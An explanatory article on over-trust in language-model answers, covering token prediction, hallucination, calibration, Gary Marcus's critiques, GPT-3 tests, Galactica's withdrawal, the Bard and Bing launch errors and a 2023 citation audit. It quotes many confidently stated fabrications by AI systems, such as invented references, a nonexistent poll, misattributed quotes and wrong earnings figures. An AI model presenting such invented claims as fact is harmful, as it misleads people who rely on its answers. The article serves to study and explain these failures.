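# Over-trust in language model answers to science questions and factual queries

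## How a language model answers a factual question, and what over-trust means

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how a given text is likely to continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on these models, and search engines use them to write answers above their lists of links. People ask them many questions with checkable answers, such as the date of a treaty or the safe dose of a drug. The reply is usually fluent and sounds confident, whether or not it is right. Over-trust means believing an answer, or the system behind it, to be more reliable than it is. The harm this does depends on how often the system is wrong and how well readers can tell when it is.

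### From question to answer

*The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of asking which actress played Rose in the 1997 film *Titanic*. The software first cuts the question into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, because a model works only by adding and multiplying. From these numbers the model computes a probability for each token that could come next. "Kate" receives a high probability and nearly every other token a tiny one. The software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again on the longer text. After "Kate" is added, "Winslet" becomes the likely continuation. The process repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer.

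Writing t1, t2, t3 for the successive tokens, the probability of a whole answer is a product:

P(answer | question) = P(t1 | question) × P(t2 | question, t1) × P(t3 | question, t1, t2) × …

The model does not always choose the likeliest token at each step. Developers control this randomness with a setting called temperature. A low temperature keeps the output close to the likeliest tokens, which suits factual questions, and a higher one produces more varied text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains that, because of this randomness, the same question can get different answers.

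The loop never compares the answer with a record of the facts. The probabilities are for words, and for *Titanic* the likely words are also the true ones because many texts pair the role with the actress. Few texts give the birthday of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for the day and month, and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. The model's probability was presumably spread thinly across many dates, but the loop still had to pick something, and the date on the screen doesn't show how low its probability was, so "15 June" looks as certain as "Kate Winslet".

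A language model can do more than match familiar phrases. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, traced a model's internal activity as it answered a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the model combined a representation of "Dallas is in Texas" with a separate one for "the capital of Texas is Austin". When the researchers replaced Texas with California inside the model, the output changed to Sacramento. Many current systems also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, credits this step with marked gains in mathematics, coding and science. The model still produces its final answer token by token, though, and a chain of reasoning can go wrong.

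### Where the facts come from

The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model. At each point the model guesses the next word, and the training software compares the guess with the actual next word. It then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the right word more likely next time. The model learns facts in the process because they improve its predictions. For example, learning who starred in *Titanic* helps it predict film reviews. OpenAI describes the result as a set of adjusted numbers with no copies of the training text inside, so there is no entry for *Titanic* that someone could open and correct. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the training text also has no labels for true and false. The model learns from examples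 of fluent language, which can include false sentences that are as fluent as true ones.

Pretraining alone yields a "base model", which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on chosen examples, then rewarding some outputs and penalising others. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards answers that people prefer, while a variant for mathematics and code rewards answers that a program can verify as correct. Most of what a chatbot can state about the world comes from pretraining, while post-training shapes how it replies, including how readily it says "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage that reply because they give full marks for a lucky guess and none for declining to answer.

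An answer that draws only on the weights comes from the model's trained memory, which goes out of date. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, give the example of football's world champions. "Argentina" was correct from 2022 until Spain won the 2026 final, and a model whose training text ends before that final will go on favouring Argentina. The remedy is retrieval, in which software fetches documents, usually web pages, and adds their text to the prompt. The model uses the same prediction loop as before, but the text it continues now includes the relevant passage. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which gave the technique its usual name, stressed that people can inspect and revise knowledge kept in documents, and that replacing the documents updates the answers the system can give without retraining the model.

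Retrieval can also introduce errors. The retrieved page may be false or a joke. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) opens its discussion of such errors with a case from February 2025, when Google's AI Overview, the generated answer shown above ordinary search results, presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. Even when the page is right, the model may depart from it, because the model also draws on what it learned in training and does not always follow the text in the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues find that the phrasing of the question alone can change which of the two it follows. An unsupported claim is a statement that the cited pages do not back. It may still be true, but the citation gives no reason to think so.

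The main advantage of a retrieved answer is that it can include links for the reader to check. But readers may not follow the links, and may mistake their presence for evidence that someone has checked the answer. Readers also don't always choose whether an answer is retrieved. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may search on its own when a question would benefit from current information. One reply in a conversation can therefore draw on a web search while another does not, and the citations are the main visible difference.

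### Errors of the model and errors of the reader

A hallucination is a plausible model-generated statement that is false or has no basis in the model's sources. The word misleadingly suggests a disturbance of perception, but the loop that produced "15 June" was working exactly as it does when it produces "Kate Winslet". A model or a person abstains by declining to answer, or by saying that they do not know, instead of guessing. A model that abstains often may give fewer correct answers than one that always guesses and still mislead its readers less, so a count of correct answers does not by itself show how many false ones a system gives.

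Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it gives answers at 80% confidence, just as it should rain on about 80% of the days when a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain. Calibrated confidence can still be unhelpful. In a town where it rains three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help people decide which days to carry an umbrella.

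The terms for describing a reader's trust are older than chatbots. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on autopilots, ships and factory controls. One of its cases is the *Royal Majesty*, a cruise ship whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automatic navigation failed. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. In their account, over-trust is trust that exceeds what the system can do. Under-trust, which they call distrust, is trust that falls short of what the system can do, and it leads people to reject useful help.

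Over-reliance, the behaviour that over-trust leads to, is acting on or repeating a wrong answer because a system gave it. The attitude and the behaviour are only loosely linked. A nurse may think highly of a chatbot and still look up every dose, while a student with ten minutes left may copy an answer that seems doubtful. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds that over-reliance is typically unintentional.

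Crossing the quality of the answer with the reader's response gives four outcomes:

| | Reader accepts the answer | Reader rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | The reader gains a correct answer | The reader loses a correct answer, the mistake that under-trust leads to |
| **Answer is wrong** | Over-reliance | The reader avoids the error |

Two of the four are mistakes, and a remedy for one can easily increase the other. A warning that makes readers doubt everything will reduce over-reliance, but it will also lead them to reject correct answers. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, therefore favour a demanding standard, that people should be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Someone who accepts every answer gets all the correct ones without meeting this standard, and ends up exactly as accurate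 as the system. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) uses simple arithmetic to show how much it matters which answers a person overrides. If a system is right two times in three and a person follows it two times in three, the final accuracy is 100% when the person overrides and corrects exactly the wrong answers, but 33% when the person overrides only correct ones.

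Rejecting a correct answer and accepting a wrong one seldom do equal harm. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) makes this point about community health workers. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on training, supervisors and colleagues, so the patient gets the usual care, but a worker who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. This reasoning assumes there is a decent alternative to the model's answer. For a person with no doctor within reach, rejecting a correct answer could do more harm than accepting a wrong one.

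### One hundred answers

In a hypothetical example, a reader asks a chatbot 100 factual questions and expects 90 of the answers to be right, but only 75 are. The reader picks 10 answers at random, checks them thoroughly enough to expose any error, and believes the other 90.

The ten checks catch an average of 2.5 of the 25 wrong answers, so the reader believes the other 22.5. Expecting ten errors doesn't reduce that number, because nothing marks which answers are wrong. In the terms of the table, the reader accepts 75 right answers and 22.5 wrong ones, avoids 2.5 errors and rejects no right answers. Over-trust in the system, measured as expected minus actual accuracy, starts at 15 percentage points.

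The checks also show the reader how accurate the system is. If a system is right 75 times in 100, ten checks will turn up at least one error about 95% of the time. A reader who finds two or three errors has good reason to stop expecting 90 correct answers in 100.

Now suppose accuracy rises to 95% and the reader stops checking. The reader believes all five errors, but that is far better than believing 22.5, even though the share of errors believed has risen from 90% to 100%. Ten random checks would have caught only half an error on average, so it is hard to call the reader foolish for stopping.

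The gain shrinks if the better system attracts more use. At five errors per hundred, someone who asks 450 questions without checking believes 22.5 false answers, as many as before. Experience will do little to correct the habit of not checking, because even a reader who checked ten answers in each hundred would find no errors in about 58% of those rounds.

A reader who takes every answer from a 95%-accurate system as certain overestimates its overall accuracy by five points, which is the most anyone can overestimate it. Over-trust in individual answers can be much higher, because errors may cluster. Suppose the system answers 90 questions about well-known topics with one error, and ten about obscure topics with four. Its overall accuracy is 95%, but its accuracy on the obscure topics is only 60%. A reader who expects 95% everywhere is right about the system as a whole but over-trusts its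 answers on obscure topics by 35 points. Lee and See use the term "poor resolution" for cases like this, where a system's capability varies widely but a person's trust hardly changes with it. Readers are also least likely to notice mistakes unaided on obscure topics.

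## Gary Marcus's early critique and the withdrawal of Galactica, 2020–2022

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, traces hallucination to a weakness he described in 2001 in neural networks, the family of programs that includes language models. In his account, these networks learn which properties and words go together but keep no separate record of each person or thing, so a fact about one can end up in a sentence about another. He tested GPT-3 in 2020, and in November 2022 he was among the first critics of Galactica, a model for scientists whose public demo Meta removed within days.

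### The argument of 2001

Marcus devotes a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) to the difference between kinds and individuals. People know some things about cats in general and other things about one cat, Felix. They also keep facts about different individuals apart, so someone who hears that Aunt Esther has won the lottery does not assume that Aunt Elaine has too. Marcus argued that the neural networks then popular in psychology had no adequate way to make these distinctions.

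Those networks were small enough to draw on a page. In a typical one, each input unit stood for a property, such as having whiskers or four legs, and training adjusted the connections from the active inputs to the correct output. After training on several whiskered, four-legged animals that meow, the network would predict that a new animal with the same properties meows. It could generalise because the old and new examples overlapped, activating some of the same units. But overlap also makes the network apply facts about one individual to similar individuals. If Esther and Elaine share most of their properties, training the network on Esther's win also strengthens its prediction that Elaine has won.

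Twins are the extreme case, which researchers call the two-horses problem. The features that represent one horse also represent its twin, so switching them on for both horses looks the same as switching them on for one. A stronger signal doesn't indicate a second horse, because it usually means that the network has a clearer view of a single horse.

Marcus also compared a network with children. In an experiment by Cristina Sorrentino, three-year-olds saw a stuffed bear in a colourful bib and heard "This is Zavy". The experimenter then moved the bear, took off its bib, and put the bib on an identical bear standing in the old spot. When asked which bear was Zavy, the children pointed to the first one. Marcus gave a network the same task, and its "Zavy" unit responded more strongly to the second bear. Training had tied the name to the properties present when the name was given, including the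 bib that the second bear now wore.

Marcus's remedy was to give each individual a separate record with a permanent identifier, like a social security number. The system could add facts to the record, and the identifier would stay the same when the individual's properties changed. Marcus stressed that he objected only to a popular type of neural network that lacked such records, not to neural networks in general. His chapter does not mention hallucination, and the networks it discusses had only a few dozen units, far fewer than a modern language model.

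The psychologists McClelland and Plaut agreed that a network generalises only where a new item activates some of the same units as earlier ones, but denied that the overlap has to be present in the input. A network with inner layers, of which language models have many, can develop its own internal representations, so similar inputs may be represented differently in later layers.

Another of Marcus's early experiments is easier to apply to language models. In *‘Not on the Best Path’*, an interview with Hoffmann, he recalls training networks in 1998 to output whatever number they received. The training used only even numbers, written in binary. The networks reproduced some new even numbers correctly but failed systematically on odd ones. Every even binary number ends in 0, so the training had never included a 1 in the last place. Marcus concluded that networks are good at filling gaps between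 their training examples but poor at going beyond them. If that holds for language models, their answers will be least reliable on topics that the training text barely covers.

### Henrietta the chicken

In 2023 a reader sent Marcus a ChatGPT answer in which he had a pet chicken named Henrietta, though he has never owned a chicken. In *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument*, Marcus suggests a possible origin. An illustrator called Gary Oswalt worked on a book titled *Henrietta Gets a Nest*, and the model may have conflated the two Garys. This would be the Aunt Esther error again, with fragments of text in place of features such as whiskers and legs. Marcus offers the explanation only as a "perhaps", and nobody traced the sentence through the model, so the example illustrates his theory but doesn't confirm it.

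A second, more detailed case comes from *Why DO large language models hallucinate?*, a May 2025 post in which Marcus examines a biography of the actor Harry Shearer from Google's AI Overviews. The biography correctly credited Shearer with voicing characters in *The Simpsons* and playing the bassist in *This Is Spinal Tap*. But it wrongly described him as British (he was born in Los Angeles), named the bassist David Stanhill instead of Derek Smalls, and gave him a part in *Jaws*. Marcus compares the process to filling in a form with blanks for nationality, profession and claim to fame. The model fills each blank with words that often occur near names like Shearer's, and many entertainers are British. Each error is the right kind of detail for its blank, so a reader can't tell from the biography alone which details are wrong.

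Marcus concludes that language models lack both a database of records and a "world model", an internal account of what exists and how it behaves that a system can consult and update. In *Humans versus Machines*, he adds that the same process produces true and false statements, and that some errors would remain even if the training data were perfect.

That fits the token-by-token loop. His stronger claim, that models know only which words predict which other words, is harder to defend. Anthropic's experiment with Texas and California suggests that a model can hold something like a representation of a particular place and reason from it. Such a representation is still not the separate record Marcus asked for, but his points about reliability and updating are better supported than his denial that models have any knowledge of the world. Kalai and colleagues offer a different explanation, which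 stresses rare facts and tests that reward guessing.

In practice, retrieval is the closest thing to such records. But the Shearer biography came from a search product, and Marcus points out that checking Shearer's Wikipedia page would have exposed most of the errors in seconds.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has objected that people confabulate all the time, and cited Marcus's own account of these systems as an example. Marcus replied that people misremember, lie and argue badly but rarely invent a stranger's pet, and that similar errors can have different causes. If he is right, the difference helps explain over-trust, because readers are used to looking for signs of human error, such as vagueness or an obvious motive, and these are missing from a confident sentence about Henrietta, the invented pet.

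### The GPT-3 tests

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wanted to test it, but OpenAI did not give them access, so their colleague Douglas Summers-Stay ran the prompts for them that August. They published a selection in MIT Technology Review's *GPT-3, Bloviator* and all 157 tests in Marcus and Davis (2020), *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. Most prompts were the opening of a little story, which GPT-3 continued.

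In one story, "you" absent-mindedly pour a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. It looks fine, you have a cold and can't smell it, and you are thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a defence lawyer due in court finds that his suit trousers are stained but his expensive French bathing suit is clean. In GPT-3's continuation, he wears the bathing suit, and a bailiff escorts him to the courtroom. In a third, a dining table has to go through a doorway that is too narrow for it, and in the continuation the door is removed and cut in half with a table saw.

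Marcus and Davis explained the first result by saying that phrases like "you are now dead" often follow phrases like "so you drink it", and that GPT-3 reproduced this pattern without working out whether the mixture was harmful. Their full list of examples supports this explanation better than the single example does. With randomness turned off, they ran the same story with bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant in place of grape juice. The drinker went to hospital in those three versions and died only in the one with the harmless drink, so the story's structure seems to have affected the outcome more than the choice of liquid did.

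GPT-3 may, however, have been writing a plausible ending rather than misjudging the drink. In 2020 it was a base model that continued text, and the mention of a blocked nose clearly foreshadows a poisoning, so a human author might also have ended the story with the drinker's death. When Marcus and Davis turned the story into a multiple-choice question about safe and dangerous mixtures, GPT-3 picked "safe". A LessWrong post, *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, reports a similar effect with questions that Marcus had used on the previous model. GPT-3 handled all of them well when they were presented as a conversation with Stephen Hawking, described in the prompt as very smart and always correct.

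Marcus and Davis had anticipated the objection that a differently worded prompt could have produced the right response. They replied that nobody can tell in advance which wording will do so. Someone who already knows the answer can easily reword the prompt until the output improves, but someone who is asking because they don't know can't tell when to stop.

### What a hand-picked sample can show

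Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, but they call these numbers "essentially meaningless". They designed the prompts to be hard, tried them first on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and threw out every prompt that the game handled reasonably. They did not record how many they threw out.

About 80 distinct prompts survived the screening, but the number Marcus and Davis started with is missing. If they wrote 100, the game failed on 80% of them, and if they wrote 800, it failed on 10%. The published list would look the same in either case, so readers can't use it to estimate how often GPT-3 went wrong, even on hard questions.

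The list can still show that certain failures happen. A single response in which grape juice kills someone is enough to refute the idea that GPT-3 had a dependable grasp of everyday life. Comparisons within the list, like the one between bleach and grape juice, also remain fairly sound despite the screening. But the list can't support the article's broad verdict that "you can never really trust what it says", if that is meant as an estimate of how much trust GPT-3 deserved. A system that fails once in a thousand questions and one that fails every other time can both produce a page of absurd examples.

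In 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander retested six of the published failures on an improved GPT-3 and got four correct answers, one doubtful and one wrong. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that retesting only failures can reveal improvement but never decline. They reran the whole set as 80 tests and scored 50% as successes, against 45% in 2020, a difference small enough to be chance. Some answers had got worse. For example, when asked how many frogs are on a log after two of six leave and three join, the 2020 version correctly answered seven, but the new one answered five. Their objection to Alexander was fair, but their own screening in 2020 had biased the results in the opposite direction.

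The change in the kind of error matters more for over-trust. Davis and Marcus found that the newer model was much less likely to say something laughable or wander off the subject, and that its mistakes tended to be subtler. Hardly anyone would believe that grape juice is deadly, so a model that fails almost as often but makes plausible mistakes is more likely to mislead.

Alexander's larger point in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* was that failures at one model size were poor evidence of a permanent limit, because GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as GPT-2 and did noticeably better. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%. One child proves little, but the result makes it harder to treat each mistake as a sign that all understanding is missing. Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find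 many failures in GPT-4 within a day, and Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. Both therefore expected failures to continue, but they disagreed about whether failures would become rare. The later gains in mathematics, coding and science recorded in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* favour Alexander on that question.

### Three days of Galactica

Meta opened the Galactica demo to the public on 15 November 2022. It had trained the model on data that included 48 million scientific papers. *Galactica's dis-assemblage* (Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon, 2025) quotes Meta's stated ambition as "a single neural network for powering scientific tasks". According to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica, the doomed model* (2023), Meta advertised that the model could summarise academic literature, solve mathematical problems, write encyclopedia articles and annotate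 molecules. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, tweeted that anyone could type in a text and get a paper "with relevant references, formulas, and everything".

Scientists who tried Galactica found invented references and entirely wrong articles, all in good scholarly style. A blogger at AI Weirdness, which covers the oddities of machine learning, asked it for the approved medical uses of Bigfoot's toenail clippings. Galactica listed venous leg ulcers and neuropathic pain, and named an alkaloid among the active ingredients. A commenter on Marcus's newsletter requested an encyclopedia entry on Tom Cruise's genetic code. The entry described a real laboratory technique for comparing DNA, then a lawsuit by Cruise against a testing company. The commenter called the lawsuit totally fictional.

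Marcus, in *A Few Words About Bullshit*, published similar examples from a friend and called them "pitch perfect and utterly bogus" imitations of science. He found it frightening that readers could not separate the truth from the invention in the system's output, and he soon raised the same objection to chatbots in search engines. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, complained that Galactica was wrong but sounded authoritative. AI Business' *Meta’s Galactica AI Criticized as ‘Dangerous’ for Science* quotes his warning of "an era of deep scientific fakes". In a remark collected in The Algorithmic Bridge's *Galactica*, the biologist Carl Bergstrom said that the site pretended to be "a portal to knowledge" when it was a random generator of bullshit.

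Meta took the demo down on 17 November. LeCun announced that it was no longer possible to have fun by "casually misusing it", and added "Happy?" He also linked approvingly to a tweet that blamed Marcus and people like him for abusing the model and depriving everyone of a useful demo, according to *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism* (2022), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog. The blog's author found it strange to blame critics for a company's decision to withdraw its own product. MIT Technology Review's report, excerpted in Slashdot's *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online*, attributed the episode to "hubris" and an industry-wide blind spot about the limits of language models.

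LeCun's defense had some merit. The screenshots were another hand-picked sample, and someone who asks about Bigfoot's toenails is unlikely to be deceived by the reply. Meta had also acknowledged the weakness. Meta AI's *Galactica 120B* (2022), the model card or technical description published with the model, names researchers as the main intended users and cautions against production use without safeguards because language models can hallucinate.

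But questions with false premises are not always tricks. A history teacher who commented on Marcus's post gave the example of asking why Catherine the Great emancipated the serfs. The right reply is that she didn't; Alexander II did. A student could ask that in good faith, and a system that supplies reasons for an event that never happened would do real damage. Meta's model card also told developers to add safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with LeCun's tweet inviting the public to type something in and receive a paper.

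Meta's own test results are a better guide to Galactica's reliability than either side's anecdotes, since nobody chose the test questions because Galactica got them wrong. AI Business reports that Galactica scored 41.3% on the mathematical part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, against 35.7% for DeepMind's Chinchilla. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, it scored 20.4% against 8.8% for a much larger Google model. Galactica did outperform both models, as Meta said, but it still got about four in five of the MATH problems wrong, and blind guessing would score 25% on MMLU's four-option questions. These figures cover only mathematics, but they suggest that readers should not take Galactica's scientific writing on trust.

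### Why scientific style misleads

A scholarly style is a reasonable but imperfect clue to the quality of text written by people. It takes years to learn to write like a scientist, and people mostly do so while learning the science. Reviewers and editors then reject some of what is wrong, though retracted papers show that they miss some errors.

A language model learns the style of scientific writing more readily than the facts, because style is the most regular part. Millions of papers format their references alike and use the same cautious phrases, while a particular finding may appear in only one or two, so training on next-word prediction gives the model far more practice with style than with any single fact. Invented citations are the clearest result. Marcus observes that models reproduce the structure of a reference correctly but often make up the title, journal and page numbers.

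A small calculation shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose that 80% of the sound explanations people write are in a scholarly style, and 20% of the unsound ones. A reader who starts with no idea whether an explanation is sound, and then notices the style, should reason as follows:

P(sound | style) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

Suppose that a model writes everything in that style, and that half of its explanations are sound. The style no longer carries any information, so the probability that an explanation is sound stays at 0.5. A reader who keeps the habit that worked well in the library still arrives at 0.8 and over-trusts the answer by 30 percentage points.

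Scientific prose also makes answers harder to check. Careful readers look for specifics, such as a named compound or a cited paper, and Galactica supplied plenty of both. To discover that a reference is invented, readers have to search for it, and failing to find it proves little because real papers can be hard to find too. Specialists can do this quickly in their own field, but the people who most want a machine to summarise the literature are usually not specialists, and they may have only the style to judge by.

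## Chatbots enter web search, December 2022 to 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within weeks commentators predicted it would displace Google. Several startups were already combining language models with web search, and Google and Microsoft announced their own versions in February 2023. Marcus warned that these products presented true and made-up claims in the same authoritative prose. Errors in both companies' launch material, and an audit of four products that spring, supported his warning. He had also thought people might give up on generated answers, but they did not.

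### An index and a text predictor

The New York Times had called ChatGPT a "code red" for Google. At the end of December 2022, Marcus replied in *Is ChatGPT Really a “Code Red” for Google Search?* that search engines and language models do different jobs. A traditional search engine uses an index that connects keywords to web addresses, and its operator can change one entry without changing the rest. A language model predicts text and has no such entries. ChatGPT could not identify Twitter's current owner, for example, and updating a model typically meant retraining it, which could take weeks or months.

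A search index leads users to a published page, where they can read the full page and see who wrote it. Marcus quotes Michael Ma, founder of the research tool ResearchRabbit, who said that pure chat yields only lines of text, "and your discovery journey ends".

An index does not check facts either, and will send people to a false page as readily as to a true one, but it lets them see where a claim comes from before they decide whether to believe it. A chatbot's answer may combine claims from several sources, or from no particular source, and the text does not show which claim came from where. Marcus had been making a version of this complaint since 2001, when he objected that neural networks keep no separate record of each individual.

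### Four searches

An author friend of Marcus's had asked ChatGPT for the name of an early-2000s British comedy film about Orthodox Jews, and for the opinion poll that found that most Americans feel they constantly have to watch what they say. The friend got "zero usable hits". Marcus then tried both questions on products designed for search.

YouChat, from the search company You.com, answered the film question with *A Mighty Wind*. Christopher Guest directed that film and it came out in 2003, but it is not British and has nothing to do with Orthodox Jews. According to Marcus, the description of the film in the question and the statement about Guest's film were each fine as phrases, but the model joined them without establishing that they belonged together.

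YouChat's answer cited a 2019 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre. Marcus could find no such poll on the topic. When he asked again, the percentages changed, and when he asked for a link, YouChat did not provide one.

Perplexity did supply real references, but the 2019 Pew study it linked to was mainly about religion. The friend had wanted a 2020 Cato Institute study, which Marcus found halfway down a page of ordinary search results.

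In the fourth search, another friend asked Neeva, a rival search engine, about Marcus's own views. Neeva returned a biography that was about 90% correct, but it credited Marcus, a well-known sceptic about AI, with the claim that AI would provide 90% of jobs within a few years. The article Neeva linked to showed that the researcher Feiyue Wang had made the claim in the opening keynote of a 2017 conference in Beijing, where Marcus also spoke.

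The Neeva error is the most informative of the four because the software found a relevant article containing the claim, but the model then attributed the claim to the wrong person. The link let Marcus work out what had happened, but he already knew he had never said it, and a stranger reading the biography would have had no reason to click.

The author's two questions also carry different risks. Someone trying to remember a film will usually recognise the right title, so *A Mighty Wind* would waste a few seconds of that person's time. Hardly anyone can recognise a forgotten percentage, so the invented poll figures could easily have ended up in the friend's book.

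Four searches are too few to show how often these products failed, and Marcus was using them to support an argument. They are still better evidence than his GPT-3 prompts, which he and Davis had screened for difficulty, because the film and poll questions came from someone who wanted the answers.

### Bard and Bing

Google's chief executive, Pichai (2023), announced the company's chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 in *An important next step on our AI journey*. He promised "fresh, high-quality responses" that drew on the web, and suggested using Bard to explain the James Webb Space Telescope's discoveries to a nine-year-old. A short animation on Twitter showed Bard answering that request. The answer included the false claim that the telescope had taken the very first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope took the first such pictures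 in 2004, as Coulter and Bensinger reported for Reuters in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*.

Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by as much as 9% on 8 February, and the company lost about $100 billion in market value. The headline of NPR's report by Olson (2023), *Google’s AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad*, attributed the whole loss to the telescope error, but nobody can say how much of the fall the error caused. Coulter and Bensinger also point to a Google event that day, which did not explain how or when Bard would become part of the company's search engine, and to investors' worries about Microsoft, which had shown a chatbot version of Bing the day before.

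People got the astronomy wrong too. Gordon (2023), in *Google wasn't the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo*, wrote in Fortune that the Very Large Telescope discovered the first exoplanet in 2004. Astronomers had been discovering exoplanets since the 1990s, and took the first picture of one in 2004.

Microsoft's demonstration contained more errors than Google's. Yusuf Mehdi, a vice-president, asked Bing for the main points of an earnings report from the clothing company Gap, then for a comparison with its competitor Lululemon. Dmitri Brereton, an independent researcher, checked the answers against the companies' reports and published the results in dkb.blog's *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (2023). Some of the discrepancies were:

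| Figure | Bing's answer | Company's report |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, adjusted gross margin | 37.4% | 38.7% |
| Gap, adjusted operating margin | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| Gap, adjusted earnings per share | $0.42 | $0.71 |
| Gap, expected net sales | Growth in the low double digits | Decline in the mid-single digits |
| Lululemon, gross margin | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| Lululemon, earnings per share | $1.65 | $2.00 |

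Bing mislabeled the first figure, 37.4%, which was Gap's margin before adjustment. Brereton could not find the 5.9% or the $0.42 in the document. Bing's opening sentence about Gap's sales was entirely correct, and Brereton thought this was probably because Bing had copied it from the report.

Critics were partly wrong about one of Bing's most mocked errors. Its answer listed a short, 16-foot cord among the drawbacks of a handheld vacuum cleaner, though the article it cited described a cordless one. Willison, a blogger who had repeated the charge, apologised to Bing after learning that a corded version with the same name also exists. The answer seems to have described the corded version while citing a page about the cordless one. A shopper who trusted it would still have rejected the cordless model for having a short cord.

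Commentators were much kinder to Microsoft. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist with early access, made Bing his default search engine, and in a passage excerpted by beSpacific he warned against "fixating" on its failures. He knew that it made mistakes. When he asked how many eggs a dollar buys at 24 cents a dozen, it answered 100 instead of 50. Marcus (2023), in *Oops! How Google bombed*, complained that commentators treated Microsoft's demonstration as a revolution and Google's as a disaster, although the two companies had shown similar technology with similar bugs within a day of each other. He noted that nobody had explained the difference.

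The different reactions to Bard's and Bing's errors were probably due partly to the effort of checking. Anyone who follows astronomy could spot Bard's error at a glance, while Bing's figures looked like any other earnings summary until someone opened the report. Brereton's post appeared on 13 February, six days after the demonstration, when the enthusiastic columns were already in print. He had not set out to find errors, according to *Microsoft’s Bing AI made several factual errors in last week’s launch demo*, a CNBC story in South Western Times. Google also had a dominant search business to lose, whereas Microsoft was the challenger.

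Gordon suggests that both employees and users trust well-written answers, so mistakes at a public event can go unnoticed for days. Haste would also explain why Microsoft's staff missed the mistakes, and nobody outside the company knows what they checked. Microsoft replied that it expected mistakes during the preview and that users' feedback would help the models improve. But users can report only the mistakes they notice, and few people noticed these.

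### The 2023 audit

Three computer scientists at Stanford University made the first large count of such errors. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) tested Bing Chat and the three products that Marcus had written about, YouChat, Perplexity and Neeva. They put 1,450 queries to each in February and March 2023. The queries were past Google searches, questions newly posted on Reddit, and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. The researchers left out ChatGPT and Bard, which did not yet place citations in their answers.

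Thirty-four paid annotators first rated how fluent and helpful each answer seemed. They then opened the cited pages and compared them with the answer, sentence by sentence. Their judgements gave two measures:

citation recall = sentences fully supported by their citations / all sentences that make a claim about the world

citation precision = citations that support their sentence / all citations

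Suppose an answer has four sentences. The first has two links, and each fully supports it. The second has one link that supports only half of it, the third has a link to an irrelevant page, and the fourth has no link. Recall is 1/4, or 25%, because only the first sentence has full support. Precision is 2/4, or 50%, because two of the four links fully support their sentence. Links that each support part of a sentence also count towards precision if together they cover all of it and no single link does. When recall is low, a reader is left with claims they can't confirm from the links. Low precision is arguably worse for trust, because a reader may assume that a link supports a claim without opening it.

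On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The products differed widely:

| | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived helpfulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| Neeva | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

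YouChat lowers the average recall considerably. The other three systems average 65%, so about a third of their sentences still lack full support. Neeva abstained on 22.7% of the queries, while the others answered nearly all of them, but Liu and colleagues found no sign that declining the harder questions had improved its citations.

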